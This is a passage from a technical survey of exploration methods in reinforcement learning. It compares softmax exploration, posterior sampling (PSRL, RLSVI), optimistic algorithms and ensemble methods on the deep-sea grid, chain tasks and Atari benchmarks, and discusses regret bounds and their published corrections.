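| 0.05 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 |
| 0.1 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 95.4 |

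The best temperature is 50 times higher for the noisiest rewards than for the least noisy. If a user chose τ = 0.05 because it worked well with noisy rewards, regret at the lowest noise level would be almost five times as high as with the best temperature. Tuning also takes far more data than the run itself. Trying six temperatures on 1,000 problems of 1,000 rounds takes six million rounds, while a real user may have only one run of 1,000. The reported regret doesn't include the tuning rounds. Kuleshov and Precup acknowledge that results depend heavily on tuning and suspect that many other studies tuned their algorithms badly.

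The starting estimates also helped. Kuleshov and Precup set every arm's initial estimate to 1, the top of the range from which they drew the true means. At a low temperature, this makes softmax exploration try untried arms first, so its exploration is partly directed toward arms that lack data.

Their simulated clinical trial was an easier problem. It compared two treatments for opioid addiction, buprenorphine–naloxone and clonidine, which in the simulation succeeded for about 69% and 17% of in-patients. The algorithm received each patient's result two weeks after the patient enrolled. The table shows the average number of successes among 360 patients.

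| Rule | In-patients | Out-patients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 154.2 | 61.8 |
| UCB1 | 227.9 | 86.3 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 235.6 | 97.7 |
| Softmax exploration | 239.2 | 91.7 |
| UCB1-Tuned | 240.7 | 95.8 |

Giving every in-patient the better drug would have led to about 248 successes, so all four adaptive rules came close to the maximum. When two treatments differ this much, a few dozen patients are enough to identify the better one, and the trial provides little evidence about how the rules would compare on a harder problem.

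The comparison with equal randomisation also overstates the benefit of adapting. The real trial assigned two patients to the better drug for every one assigned to the other. At the simulated success rates, that design would have led to about 185 successes among in-patients. Softmax exploration would have improved on that by about 29%, compared with 55% over equal randomisation.

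## The deep-sea grid: rewards that need many correct steps in a row

In every bandit so far, the agent could learn about an arm by playing it once. In a task with many steps, it may have to take a long series of particular actions before it learns anything useful, and random choices rarely produce one. Osband and colleagues built a small problem called deep-sea exploration to show how much this can matter.

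### The grid

The sea is a grid with N rows and N columns. A boat starts each episode in the top-left cell. At every step it moves down one row and one column left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. At the left edge, a left move takes it straight down.

- Each right move from a cell on the diagonal costs 0.01/N.
- Left moves are free.
- The bottom-right cell holds a chest, which the agent opens by choosing right there. The chest contains either treasure worth 1 or a bomb that costs 1, with equal probability.

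The boat can reach the chest only along the diagonal, and a single left move takes it off the diagonal for the rest of the episode. If the chest holds treasure, the best policy is to go right at every step, which earns a total reward of 0.99. If the chest holds a bomb, the best policy is to go left, which earns a total of 0.

The agent knows all of this, but not what is in the chest or which of its two actions moves it right in each cell. That action differs from cell to cell, and trying either action in a cell reveals what both do there. Nothing else is random, so the agent has to open the chest only once to know the best policy.

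### Why softmax exploration needs 2^N episodes

An agent that chooses each action with probability 1/2 goes right N times in a row with probability (1/2)^N, so it takes 2^N episodes on average to open the chest for the first time.

Softmax exploration is no faster. Until the agent opens the chest, its estimate of the contents is 0, the average of 1 and −1. The only difference it knows of between the two actions is the cost of going right. Once it knows the labels in a diagonal cell, it goes right there with probability

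P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.01 / (Nτ))),

which is below 1/2 at every finite temperature. With N = 20 and all the labels known, the average wait is about 1.05 million episodes at infinite temperature, 1.10 million at τ = 0.1 and 290 million at τ = 0.001. The best temperature for finding the chest is therefore infinite, and a cooling schedule only makes the wait longer. Starting every estimate at a high value would help, but then the starting values would be directing the search, not the softmax formula.

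An earlier version of the problem, from *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014), omits the small penalty for moving right. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of N states and has N − 1 steps. A left move always works, but a right move fails with probability 1/N and takes the agent left instead. The only reward is 1, at the right end. Until the agent first gets there, it has seen only rewards of 0, so all its estimates are 0 and softmax exploration chooses left and right with equal probability at any temperature.

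With 50 states, the agent must choose right 49 times in a row, which takes 2^49 episodes on average even if no move fails. All 49 moves succeed only 37% of the time, so the average wait is about 1.5 × 10^15 episodes. A simulator running a million episodes per second would need 48 years. These figures apply only when a single sequence of actions leads to the reward. When many sequences lead to it, random steps can be enough, as the next section shows.

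### Keeping one sample for a whole episode

At the start of each episode, posterior sampling draws a complete version of the world, including the contents of the chest and a label for every action the agent hasn't identified. The chest contains treasure in half of these draws. In those episodes, the agent moves right through the diagonal cells whose labels it knows. At the first unfamiliar cell, it follows the label it drew. That label is correct half the time, and the agent learns the true one either way.

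Each such episode therefore adds at least one cell to the route the agent knows, so about N of them are enough to reach the chest. Only half of all draws contain treasure, so the agent needs at most about 2N episodes on average. The true average is closer to N, because half of the agent's guesses at unknown labels are right.

| N | Random steps, average episodes | Posterior sampling, at most about |
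|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 100 |

If the chest holds treasure, the agent loses about 0.99 in reward every episode until it finds the treasure. At N = 20, an agent taking random steps therefore loses about a million in reward, while one using posterior sampling loses less than 40.

This works only if the agent keeps the same draw until the episode ends. If it draws a new world at every step instead, then in each diagonal cell it draws treasure with probability 1/2 and goes right, or draws a bomb and goes left. The chance of N right moves in a row is again (1/2)^N, so the agent again needs 2^N episodes on average, even though its beliefs are the same as before. Osband and colleagues criticise a 1998 algorithm by Dearden, Friedman and Russell because it drew random values from a distribution, as posterior sampling does, but drew new ones at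 every step.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Tracking uncertainty isn't enough if the agent considers only what it would learn from its next action. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it expects a good reward or expects to learn something immediately. It tries one action in the first cell to learn the labels. After that, going right from the first cell carries a penalty and reveals nothing new about that cell, so the agent goes left in every later episode and is unlikely ever to open the chest. An agent taking random steps would eventually reach it.

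Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for exploration that avoids this trap. An agent explores deeply if it takes several penalized or uninformative steps in order to reach a place where it can learn something. To do this, it must pass its uncertainty about the chest back to the cells that lead there, so that going right from the first cell looks worth trying.

An optimistic agent can also do this. It assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, so it goes right whenever it knows how and opens the chest within about N episodes. On this grid it does slightly better than posterior sampling, which assumes in half of its episodes that there is a bomb.

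In larger problems, optimistic algorithms can overestimate rewards. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that these algorithms usually set a separate range of plausible values for each state and action, then assume the best case for all of them at once. Suppose an agent moves at random to one of many states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0. After a few hundred episodes, the average reward is clearly about 1/2. But if the agent has visited each state only a few times, assuming the best case for every state gives an estimate that is far too high.

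A more careful optimistic algorithm would consider which combinations of values are plausible together, but finding the best combination may take too much computation. Posterior sampling avoids this problem because it plans for only one drawn world at a time. Osband and Van Roy also prove that, if the agent's prior is correct, the Bayes regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice the regret bound for any optimistic algorithm with a standard type of proof.

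### PSRL: sampling a model

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000, directly extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps.

1. Choose a prior over models of the environment. For transitions, this is usually a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each time the agent observes a next state, it adds one to that state's count.
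2. At the start of an episode, draw one complete model from the posterior, with a probability for every transition and an average reward for every action.
3. Find the best policy for that model by working backwards. At the last step, an action's value is its drawn reward. At earlier steps, it is the drawn reward plus the average value of the best action in the next state.
4. Follow that policy for all H steps of the episode.
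5. Update the posterior with what happened and return to step 2.

Osband and Van Roy tested PSRL on chains of 2 to 100 states, with ten runs at each length, and it learned the best policy in every run. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, compared with N⁵ for UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm. Doubling the chain's length therefore multiplies PSRL's learning time by about 8, whereas it roughly squares the time for softmax exploration. PSRL began with priors that encoded little knowledge, and the chains were much harder than a typical draw from those priors, so the result doesn't depend on a prior that suits the problem.

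### Corrections to the PSRL bounds

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps over all episodes. Ignoring logarithms, the original 2013 analysis showed that PSRL's Bayes regret is at most of order HS√(AT). Osband and Van Roy claimed a better bound of H√(SAT) for independent Dirichlet priors on transitions. With 400 states, this bound is smaller by a factor of 20.

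*Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021) argues that the proof of the better bound is wrong, and uses the older approach instead. The disputed step concerns the error in the average value of the next state. If the values of the next states are fixed in advance, this error doesn't grow with the number of states, S. But PSRL calculates those values from the same sampled model that gives the transition probabilities. The states that look most valuable may therefore be the ones whose sampled probabilities are too high, and in the worst case the error grows with S.

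The same kind of mistake affected a worst-case bound. In *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, Agrawal and Jia (2017) analysed an optimistic variant for tasks that continue without episodes, which draws many models and plans with the most favourable combination. They claimed regret of order D√(SAT), where D is the diameter, the longest average time the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) gave counterexamples to two of their lemmas.

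Suppose an action leads to any of a million states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 30 times. If we assign a value of 1 to the states the agent has seen and 0 to all the others, the average value in the data is 1, but the true average is at most 0.00003. A guarantee that holds even when the values depend on the data must therefore get weaker as the number of states grows. Agrawal and Jia's corrected bound is DS√(AT), no better than the known bound for UCRL2.

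Later work confirmed that PSRL's Bayes regret can have the better dependence on S. *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained a rate matching the 2017 claim without requiring Dirichlet priors. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proved that the main term in unmodified PSRL's Bayes regret grows at the best possible worst-case rate. This holds for any prior, including those where learning about one action changes the agent's beliefs about others.

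All these results for PSRL concern Bayes regret, so PSRL could still learn slowly on particular hard problems, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. According to *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026), nobody has yet proved a worst-case bound for unmodified PSRL, and the best worst-case rates are known only for optimistic variants. That paper proves a tight, problem-dependent regret bound for a modified version of PSRL.

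### RLSVI: sampling a value function

PSRL needs a model of every state and action, which is impractical when there are too many states to list. Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) instead draws a random value function before each episode. The function can be a table with one entry for each state and action, or a weighted sum of features. Using a weighted sum lets the agent apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

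1. Take every stored transition, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and add independent Gaussian noise with variance v to its reward. Also draw random starting guesses for the parameters of the value function.
2. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, choose parameters by least squares so that Q(s, a) is close to the noisy reward plus the largest fitted value in the next state, with a penalty for moving away from the starting guesses.
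3. During the episode, always take the action with the largest fitted Q.
4. Store the new transitions and repeat with fresh noise.

Adding noise to the rewards approximates sampling from the posterior. If an agent has tried an action n times, adding noise of variance v to each reward changes the average reward by an amount with variance v/n. The estimated values of rarely tried actions therefore change much more from one episode to the next than those of familiar actions. Osband and colleagues show that this procedure gives an exact draw from the posterior for linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. In problems with many steps, the draw is only approximate because each fit depends on the largest estimated value from the previous fit.

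Exploration is deep because the agent computes values backwards, from later steps to earlier ones. Suppose it has tried every action thousands of times except one, which it has tried once. Noise averages out for the other actions, but the sampled value of this one changes a lot between episodes. Any action that can lead to it inherits some of this variation, and so do the actions leading to those. In episodes when the sampled value is high, the whole route to the uncertain action looks attractive, and the agent follows it.

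Osband and colleagues prove that the tabular version of RLSVI has Bayes regret of order √(H³SAT), where S is now the number of states at each step. The theorem assumes independent Dirichlet priors, rewards of 0 or 1, starting guesses centred on the highest possible value and noise with variance 3H². The constants are so large that, with 20 steps, 20 states at each step, two actions and the weakest prior the theorem allows, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 20 million episodes. The theorem shows that regret grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas the wait under softmax exploration grows exponentially. The experiments are a better guide to how fast RLSVI learns in practice.

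### The 50-state chain and larger grids

On the chain of 50 states, RLSVI learned the best policy in about 500 episodes in each of five runs. Softmax exploration would need at least 2^49 episodes, or about 560 trillion, to reach the reward even once.

Part of RLSVI's speed in this test came from its features. Osband and colleagues gave it only ten, chosen so that some weighted sum of them equaled the true optimal values. The agent therefore had to learn ten weights at each step instead of a separate value for every state and action. The same features would not have helped softmax exploration, because its estimates stay at 0 until the first reward whatever the features are. In another test, on a chain of 20 states, the features were noisy copies of the true values. RLSVI remained effective when the noise was moderate but not when it was large.

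On the deep-sea grid with N = 10 and a full table of values, PSRL had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2. Osband and colleagues had adjusted all three algorithms to learn faster. They gave RLSVI noise with variance H²/25, which is 1/75 of what their theorem requires, and made PSRL and UCRL2 count each observation ten times. These changes suit a grid where nothing is random, because a single observation is enough to show what an action does. In a random environment, the same settings could make an agent too confident after a few unlucky results.

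### Noise that cancels itself out

RLSVI can also fail on the grid. *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tests a version with worst-case guarantees. In ten runs each at N = 25 and N = 30, with treasure in the chest, this version almost never reached the chest.

They attribute the failure to the independent noise at each step. If the route to the chest has 25 steps and the agent's estimates are too low by 1 unit at every step, the route looks as good as it really is only when the noise along it adds up to at least 25. If each step has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of √25 = 5, because high and low draws partly cancel. A total of 25 is then five standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 3.5 million episodes. If all 25 steps share a single draw, the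 total is 25 times that draw, so the draw only has to be at least 1, which happens in 16% of episodes.

Osband and colleagues had already warned of a related problem, that high and low draws will average out unless RLSVI reuses the same noise for each stored transition as it works backwards through the steps. But reusing noise doesn't help if the agent keeps separate data for each step, because different steps then have different transitions with independent noise.

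Multiplying the noise by five would restore the 16% chance but make the estimates less stable everywhere else. Xiong and colleagues instead draw one random number z from a standard normal distribution at the start of each episode. They add σz to the estimate for every state and action, where σ is larger for actions with fewer trials. The agent favours unfamiliar actions throughout the episode if z is positive, much as an optimistic algorithm would, and avoids them if z is negative. Posterior sampling requires one draw to last for a whole episode, and this method also uses that draw for every state.

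The repaired version learned to reach the treasure at both sizes and did about as well as UCBVI, a leading optimistic algorithm. The original version's noise was also larger, which could have explained its failure, so Xiong and colleagues ran both versions at N = 25 with the same amount of noise. The version with a shared draw still did much better.

None of the algorithms in these tests used as much noise or as large a bonus as its theory prescribes. Xiong and colleagues divided the prescribed amounts by 70,000 for all three, because otherwise none of them learned anything even on a 5-by-5 grid. The successful tests of RLSVI also used reduced noise, so the results probably conflict at least partly because each team set the noise differently. Applying RLSVI to a new problem therefore requires tuning the noise, much as softmax exploration requires tuning the temperature. But no temperature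 would help on this grid, since even the best one needs about 34 million episodes at N = 25 and a billion at N = 30.

### Worst-case bounds for randomized exploration

The shared draw also helped tighten the regret bound. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proved a worst-case bound for RLSVI with a table of values, but it grew quickly with the number of states and steps. Agrawal, Chen and Jiang (2020), in *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, reduced it by clipping the estimates, which stops the noise from producing extreme values. Xiong and colleagues combined clipping with a shared draw and noise that depends on how much the value of the next state varies. Their bound matches the lower bound of H√(SAT), and no algorithm can have a smaller worst-case regret than that.

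The table compares the growth rates, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column divides each rate by the lower bound, for a problem with ten steps and ten states per step.

| Algorithm | Worst-case regret | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| RLSVI (2019 analysis) | H^2.5 · S^1.5 · √(AT) | 316 |
| RLSVI with clipping (2020) | H²S√(AT) | 32 |
| Q-learning with posterior sampling (2025) | H²√(SAT) | 10 |
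| One shared draw per episode (2021) | H√(SAT) | 1 |

The guarantee in the last row applies only to runs of at least about H⁶S³A steps. With 20 steps per episode (H), 20 states at each step (S) and two actions (A), that is about a trillion steps.

*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) analyzes a simpler kind of algorithm, which keeps a Gaussian distribution for each action value and draws from it to choose actions. The algorithm's regret bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of H, but it takes much less computation to run because it updates its estimates from each new transition. PSRL has to solve a complete model before every episode, and RLSVI has to refit its values to all the stored data.

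## Standard benchmark environments: when random steps are enough

On a deep-sea grid with 20 rows, an agent taking random steps needs about a million episodes to open the chest. Yet agents that explore with random steps have learned to play dozens of Atari games and to control real robots. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that most reinforcement learning systems still explore with epsilon-greedy or by adding noise to their actions. Since these methods succeed so often, most benchmark tasks almost certainly differ from the grid in some important way, and several groups of researchers have tried to identify the difference.

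### Learning from random play

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, collected 155 benchmark tasks and wrote a program that listed every state in each one. The tasks were 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a set of newer video games) and 33 MiniGrid mazes, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps and no random events. From these lists, they calculated exact action values for the best policy and for the random policy, which chooses each action with equal probability.

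In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest value under the random policy is optimal. An agent in such a task can play at random, note which actions tend to lead to more reward, and then take those actions. The table compares this property with the results of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular policy-gradient algorithm, after five million steps.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
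|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with the property and 29% of those without it. PPO samples actions from a softmax, but the exponents are learned preferences, as in the gradient bandit algorithm, rather than value estimates. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about softmax exploration.

### The effective horizon

Even when the best action has the highest value under the random policy, an agent may need a huge number of random episodes to estimate those values. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple algorithm to measure how many it needs.

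1. From the current step, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence, move on to the next step and start again.

With A actions and T steps per episode, the algorithm takes T²A^k·m steps in total. This equals T²A^H, where

H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case it is about as long as the episode.

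Suppose an agent walks through a building with 20 junctions and turns left or right at each. One turn at each junction is correct, and the agent gets a reward only if it makes all 20 correct turns. If it turns correctly at the first junction and then chooses at random, it gets the reward about once in 524,000 tries. With k = 1, the agent needs about half a million random continuations per sequence (m), so H is about 1 + 19 = 20. A larger k doesn't help, because with k = 10 the agent needs only about a thousand continuations per sequence but has about a thousand sequences to test.

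Now suppose every correct turn gives a reward of 1. The agent needs to try each turn only once to tell which is correct, because the correct one leads to a total reward of at least 1 and the wrong one leads to 0. The same is true if the agent receives all the rewards together at the end, since the totals don't change.

| Rewards | Tries per action (m) | Effective horizon | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
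| 1 after 20 correct turns | about 500,000 | about 20 | about 400 million |
| 1 for each correct turn | 1 | 1 | 800 |
| The same rewards, all at the end | 1 | 1 | 800 |

The difficulty of exploration therefore depends on whether a good action followed by random ones earns noticeably more than a bad action followed by random ones, not on how long the reward is delayed.

Random steps are less useful on the deep-sea grid. With 20 rows and treasure in the chest, a right move followed by random steps incurs about 0.001 in penalties and finds the treasure twice in a million tries, so the random policy's values favour going left. The agent would have to look 13 moves ahead before going right appeared better.

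*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is always optimal in tasks that have no random events, branch like a tree and end with a reward of 1 or 0. An action's value in these tasks is the chance that random steps after it end in success, so any action with a positive value can still lead to success. The building with a single final reward meets these conditions, but the theorem helps only once the agent has good value estimates, and getting them there takes half a million tries per action.

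### How well the effective horizon predicts success

Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, is a realistic example. For the first 50 steps of the game, with three actions available, the worst-case bound is about 10^25 training steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million. PPO and DQN (deep Q-network, which usually explores with epsilon-greedy) both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

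Across the tasks that each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the number of steps needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with only 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case bound. The effective-horizon bound predicted each algorithm's step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count did (correlation 0.77).

The bound also predicted whether each algorithm would succeed at all, with 86% accuracy. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, which solved 117 of the 155 tasks, so the result is less impressive for DQN. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on these same tasks, so accuracy on new tasks would probably be lower.

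Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete list of states, so nobody can use it to choose an exploration method for a large new task. The measure also ignores generalisation, which is an agent's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. As a rough check on longer tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues ran their simple algorithm on seven full-length Atari games. The algorithm beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to tasks with random events.

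### Tasks without trapdoors

An earlier explanation ignored rewards and was based on how an agent moves. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor with 21 positions and chooses left or right at random. If a left move takes it back one position, it reaches the right end after 420 moves on average. If a left move takes it all the way back to the start, it needs about 2.1 million moves on average.

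Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, proved that under two conditions an agent can act uniformly at random for a while, then switch to the best policy it has learned, without needing exponentially many steps. The conditions are that the agent spends a reasonable share of a long random walk in every state, and that no narrow bottleneck separates one group of states from the rest. They measure bottlenecks by λ, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix built from the walk's transition probabilities.

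The condition on time spent in each state holds if actions are "locally symmetric", meaning that every action leading from one state to another has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Most grid mazes have this property, and so does Taxi, a small task about collecting and dropping off a passenger. The corridor that sends the agent back to the start lacks it. Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game, resembles that corridor because the player returns to the starting point after dying. Liu and Brunskill argue that Pong is approximately symmetric, but they ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the screen and assume a predictable opponent.

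The theorem shows how learning time grows, but its bounds are very loose. For the easy corridor, it guarantees only an even chance that the agent will try both actions in every position within 48 million steps. A bound of this kind also predicted deep reinforcement learning poorly in tests by Laidlaw and colleagues. Its correlation with PPO's learning time was 0.35, and it was typically wrong by a factor of about six million. One reason is that the bound assumes the agent must try everything, but an agent can often find the best policy without doing so.

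### The myopic exploration gap

Rewards along the way can guide an agent through a task that random steps would never complete. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, include this effect in a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap. Let π be the policy that looks best to the agent now, and let V be the average total reward of a policy. In a task with a finite list of states, the gap is

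α = max over π′ and c of [V(π′) − V(π)] / √c,

where c ≥ 1 must be large enough that the exploring agent visits every state and action at least 1/c times as often as π′ does, and as π does. A large gap means that some better policy is close enough to current behaviour for the agent to stumble on it. The number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows roughly as 1/α².

They illustrate this with a grid maze in which the agent has exactly the 13 steps it needs to reach a goal worth 1. Breadcrumbs worth 1/26 each mark the route in one version and lead away from the goal in another. The table assumes four possible moves, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and a breadcrumb every two steps. It leaves out factors for episode length and maze size.

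| Rewards | Myopic exploration gap | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | ½(ε/4)^6.5 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Breadcrumbs towards the goal | at least (ε/4)/26 | at most 1.1 million |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal, once the agent follows them | ½(ε/4)^6.5 | 3 × 10^21 |

When intermediate rewards lead toward the goal, the agent only ever has to find the next two correct moves by chance. Frequent rewards don't help if they are misleading, because the agent learns to walk away from the goal.

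Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing any policy's total reward, affects the two reward-based measures differently. It leaves the myopic exploration gap unchanged, and Dann and colleagues attribute its practical success to how high or low the agent's initial estimates are. Shaping can change the effective horizon, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether this predicts changes in learning time on 77 reshaped MiniGrid tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, so the effective horizon explains only part of shaping's effect on learning time.

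### Which results cover softmax exploration

| Result | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Effective-horizon bound | Proved for uniformly random play, tested on DQN | Tested on PPO, whose exponents are not value estimates |
| Conditions on random walks | Only ε = 1, then ε = 0 | Only infinite temperature, then zero |
| Upper bound using the myopic exploration gap | Yes, with fixed ε | Yes, with fixed temperature |
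| Matching lower bound and regret bound | Yes | No |

For softmax exploration, Dann and colleagues give a worst-case bound in which e^(−η) replaces ε. At τ = 0.1, η is 10 and e^(−η) is about 0.00005, so the guarantee is far weaker than for ε = 0.1. The bound is often too pessimistic because it assumes that estimated values differ as much as possible. When the values are close together, softmax exploration tries every action often.

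But close values cause a different problem in the breadcrumb maze. An epsilon-greedy agent with a small ε usually follows the trail it already knows and occasionally makes a random move. If one move is better than the other three by a single breadcrumb, softmax exploration at τ = 0.1 chooses it only 33% of the time, so the agent rarely reaches the end of a long trail. At τ = 0.01, it chooses the best move 94% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time, much like epsilon-greedy. The breadcrumb result can therefore apply to softmax exploration only if the temperature suits the size of the rewards.

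### Bootstrapped DQN

If random steps often suffice, directed exploration should bring smaller gains on ordinary games than on the deep-sea grid. Osband, Blundell and colleagues tested this in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), using an ensemble that imitates posterior sampling. An ordinary DQN takes recent screen images as input and estimates a value for each action. Bootstrapped DQN splits the last layers of the network into ten "heads", each with its own estimates. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes the actions that head values most highly until the episode ends.

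Bootstrapped DQN is named for training each head on a different random sample of the data. On Atari, however, all ten heads trained on the same data, because this saved computation and performance was similar. The heads still differed because they started from different random weights and each learned from its own predictions of later rewards.

"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" compares bootstrapped DQN with an epsilon-greedy DQN on 49 Atari games, with up to 200 million frames of play per game. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average. Its best scores were no better overall, as they were higher in 24 games, lower in 24, and tied in Pong.

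It also failed on some of the games that seem to need exploration most. In Montezuma's Revenge it found the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN earned no reward in 200 million. But it didn't learn properly from finding the key, and its best average score was 100, compared with about 4,750 for human players. In Frostbite it reached the second level sooner than DQN, but its performance then collapsed because the network became unstable.

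Osband and colleagues suggest that random exploration does well on Atari because, in many games, collecting small rewards is always part of the best strategy, so these rewards guide the agent toward it. They add that random exploration would be hopeless in a game that gave a small reward for dying.

Some of Bootstrapped DQN's faster learning may come from larger training updates rather than exploration. On 14 games, a measure of reward earned during early learning was 0.35 for DQN, 0.41 for the standard Bootstrapped DQN and 0.62 for a version that did not scale down the heads' combined updates. Leaving out the scaling effectively raises the learning rate of the layers that the heads share, and this change accounted for most of the gain from 0.35 to 0.62.

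### Bayesian deep Q-networks

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar kept a single network but replaced its last layer with Bayesian linear regression. The earlier layers turn the screen into 512 numbers, and each action's value is a weighted sum of them. The agent keeps a Gaussian posterior over the weights, draws one set and uses it for roughly the length of an episode. This adds little computation, but the posterior covers only the last layer and ignores uncertainty about whether the 512 numbers are the right ones.

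On 15 Atari games, the median score was 2.9 times that of a double DQN (a version of DQN that corrects for overestimated values) that explored with epsilon-greedy. The gains were small in Alien (3%), Pong (12%) and Centipede (14%). In Atlantis the score was about 80 times higher, and the agent played so well that it reached the simulator's limit on episode length.

These scores were recorded during learning, when random actions lower an epsilon-greedy agent's score. In Pong, the double DQN scored 18.8 while learning but 21, the same as the Bayesian agent, once its random actions had almost stopped. A measure of regret should include the effect of random actions, but including it exaggerates the difference between the policies the agents learned. The median ratio falls to 1.8 when the Bayesian agent is compared with published double DQN scores, which were measured after longer training and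 with almost no random actions. In five of the 15 games, the Bayesian agent's advantage is then 14% or less.

The Bayesian agent also used a learning rate ten times higher. A double DQN with the same rate learned just as fast at first, then got worse, so exploration may not explain the Bayesian agent's fast start.

Neither team tested softmax exploration on Atari, but Stadie, Levine and Abbeel tested it on 14 games in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015). They also tested a form of Thompson sampling that uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to imitate a draw from the posterior. Both methods improved significantly on epsilon-greedy, though a bonus for visiting unpredictable states gave the most consistent gains. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar later found that dropout did worse than epsilon-greedy on all four games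 they tried. The Atari evidence therefore doesn't settle whether posterior sampling beats a well-tuned softmax.

### Separating exploration from better learning

Taïga et al. (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, kept the same strong learning algorithm and changed only the exploration bonus. Recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or other hard games, and on easy games they sometimes did worse than epsilon-greedy. The study did not test posterior sampling, but it shows how easily the effect of a better learning algorithm can be mistaken for better exploration.

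*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) found that members of an ensemble that shares data can perform much worse than an agent trained alone. It also found that members learn inefficiently from episodes that other members played, which make up most of each member's data in an ensemble of ten.

The scores from 2016 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. Bootstrapped DQN took 50 million steps per game, whereas current tests are often limited to 100,000, or about two hours of play. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, used this limit to test agents on 26 Atari games that don't require advanced exploration. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human performance, a strong single agent scored 0.84 and an ensemble of five scored 0.96. The ensemble did better in 15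 of the 26 games and used about eight times as much computing time. It averaged its members' estimates to reduce errors instead of following one member at a time. Ensembles can therefore improve scores without exploring better, so a gain from an ensemble agent isn't by itself evidence for posterior sampling.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Bootstrapped DQN with a method that adds bonuses based on an ensemble's errors. The bonus method did better on all six Atari games tested, three hard to explore and three easier, with three runs per game. Because the gains included the easier games, better exploration may not fully explain them, and the paper acknowledges that the exact cause is hard to identify.

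The clearest recent gains come from tasks designed so that random steps fail. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) presents a neural-network agent that imitates posterior sampling and solved the deep-sea grid in about 600 episodes with 20 rows and about 1,900 with 50 rows. That is at least 15 times as many episodes as posterior sampling needs to reach the chest when it has an exact list of states, but vastly fewer than random steps need.

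Episode length can also determine whether a task needs directed exploration. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must find goals in a maze. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) shortened the standard episodes from 1,000 steps to 500 in the medium maze and 750 in the large one, because random wandering was an effective strategy when the robot had more time.

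## A simulated shop and neural-network bandits: when the posterior is approximate

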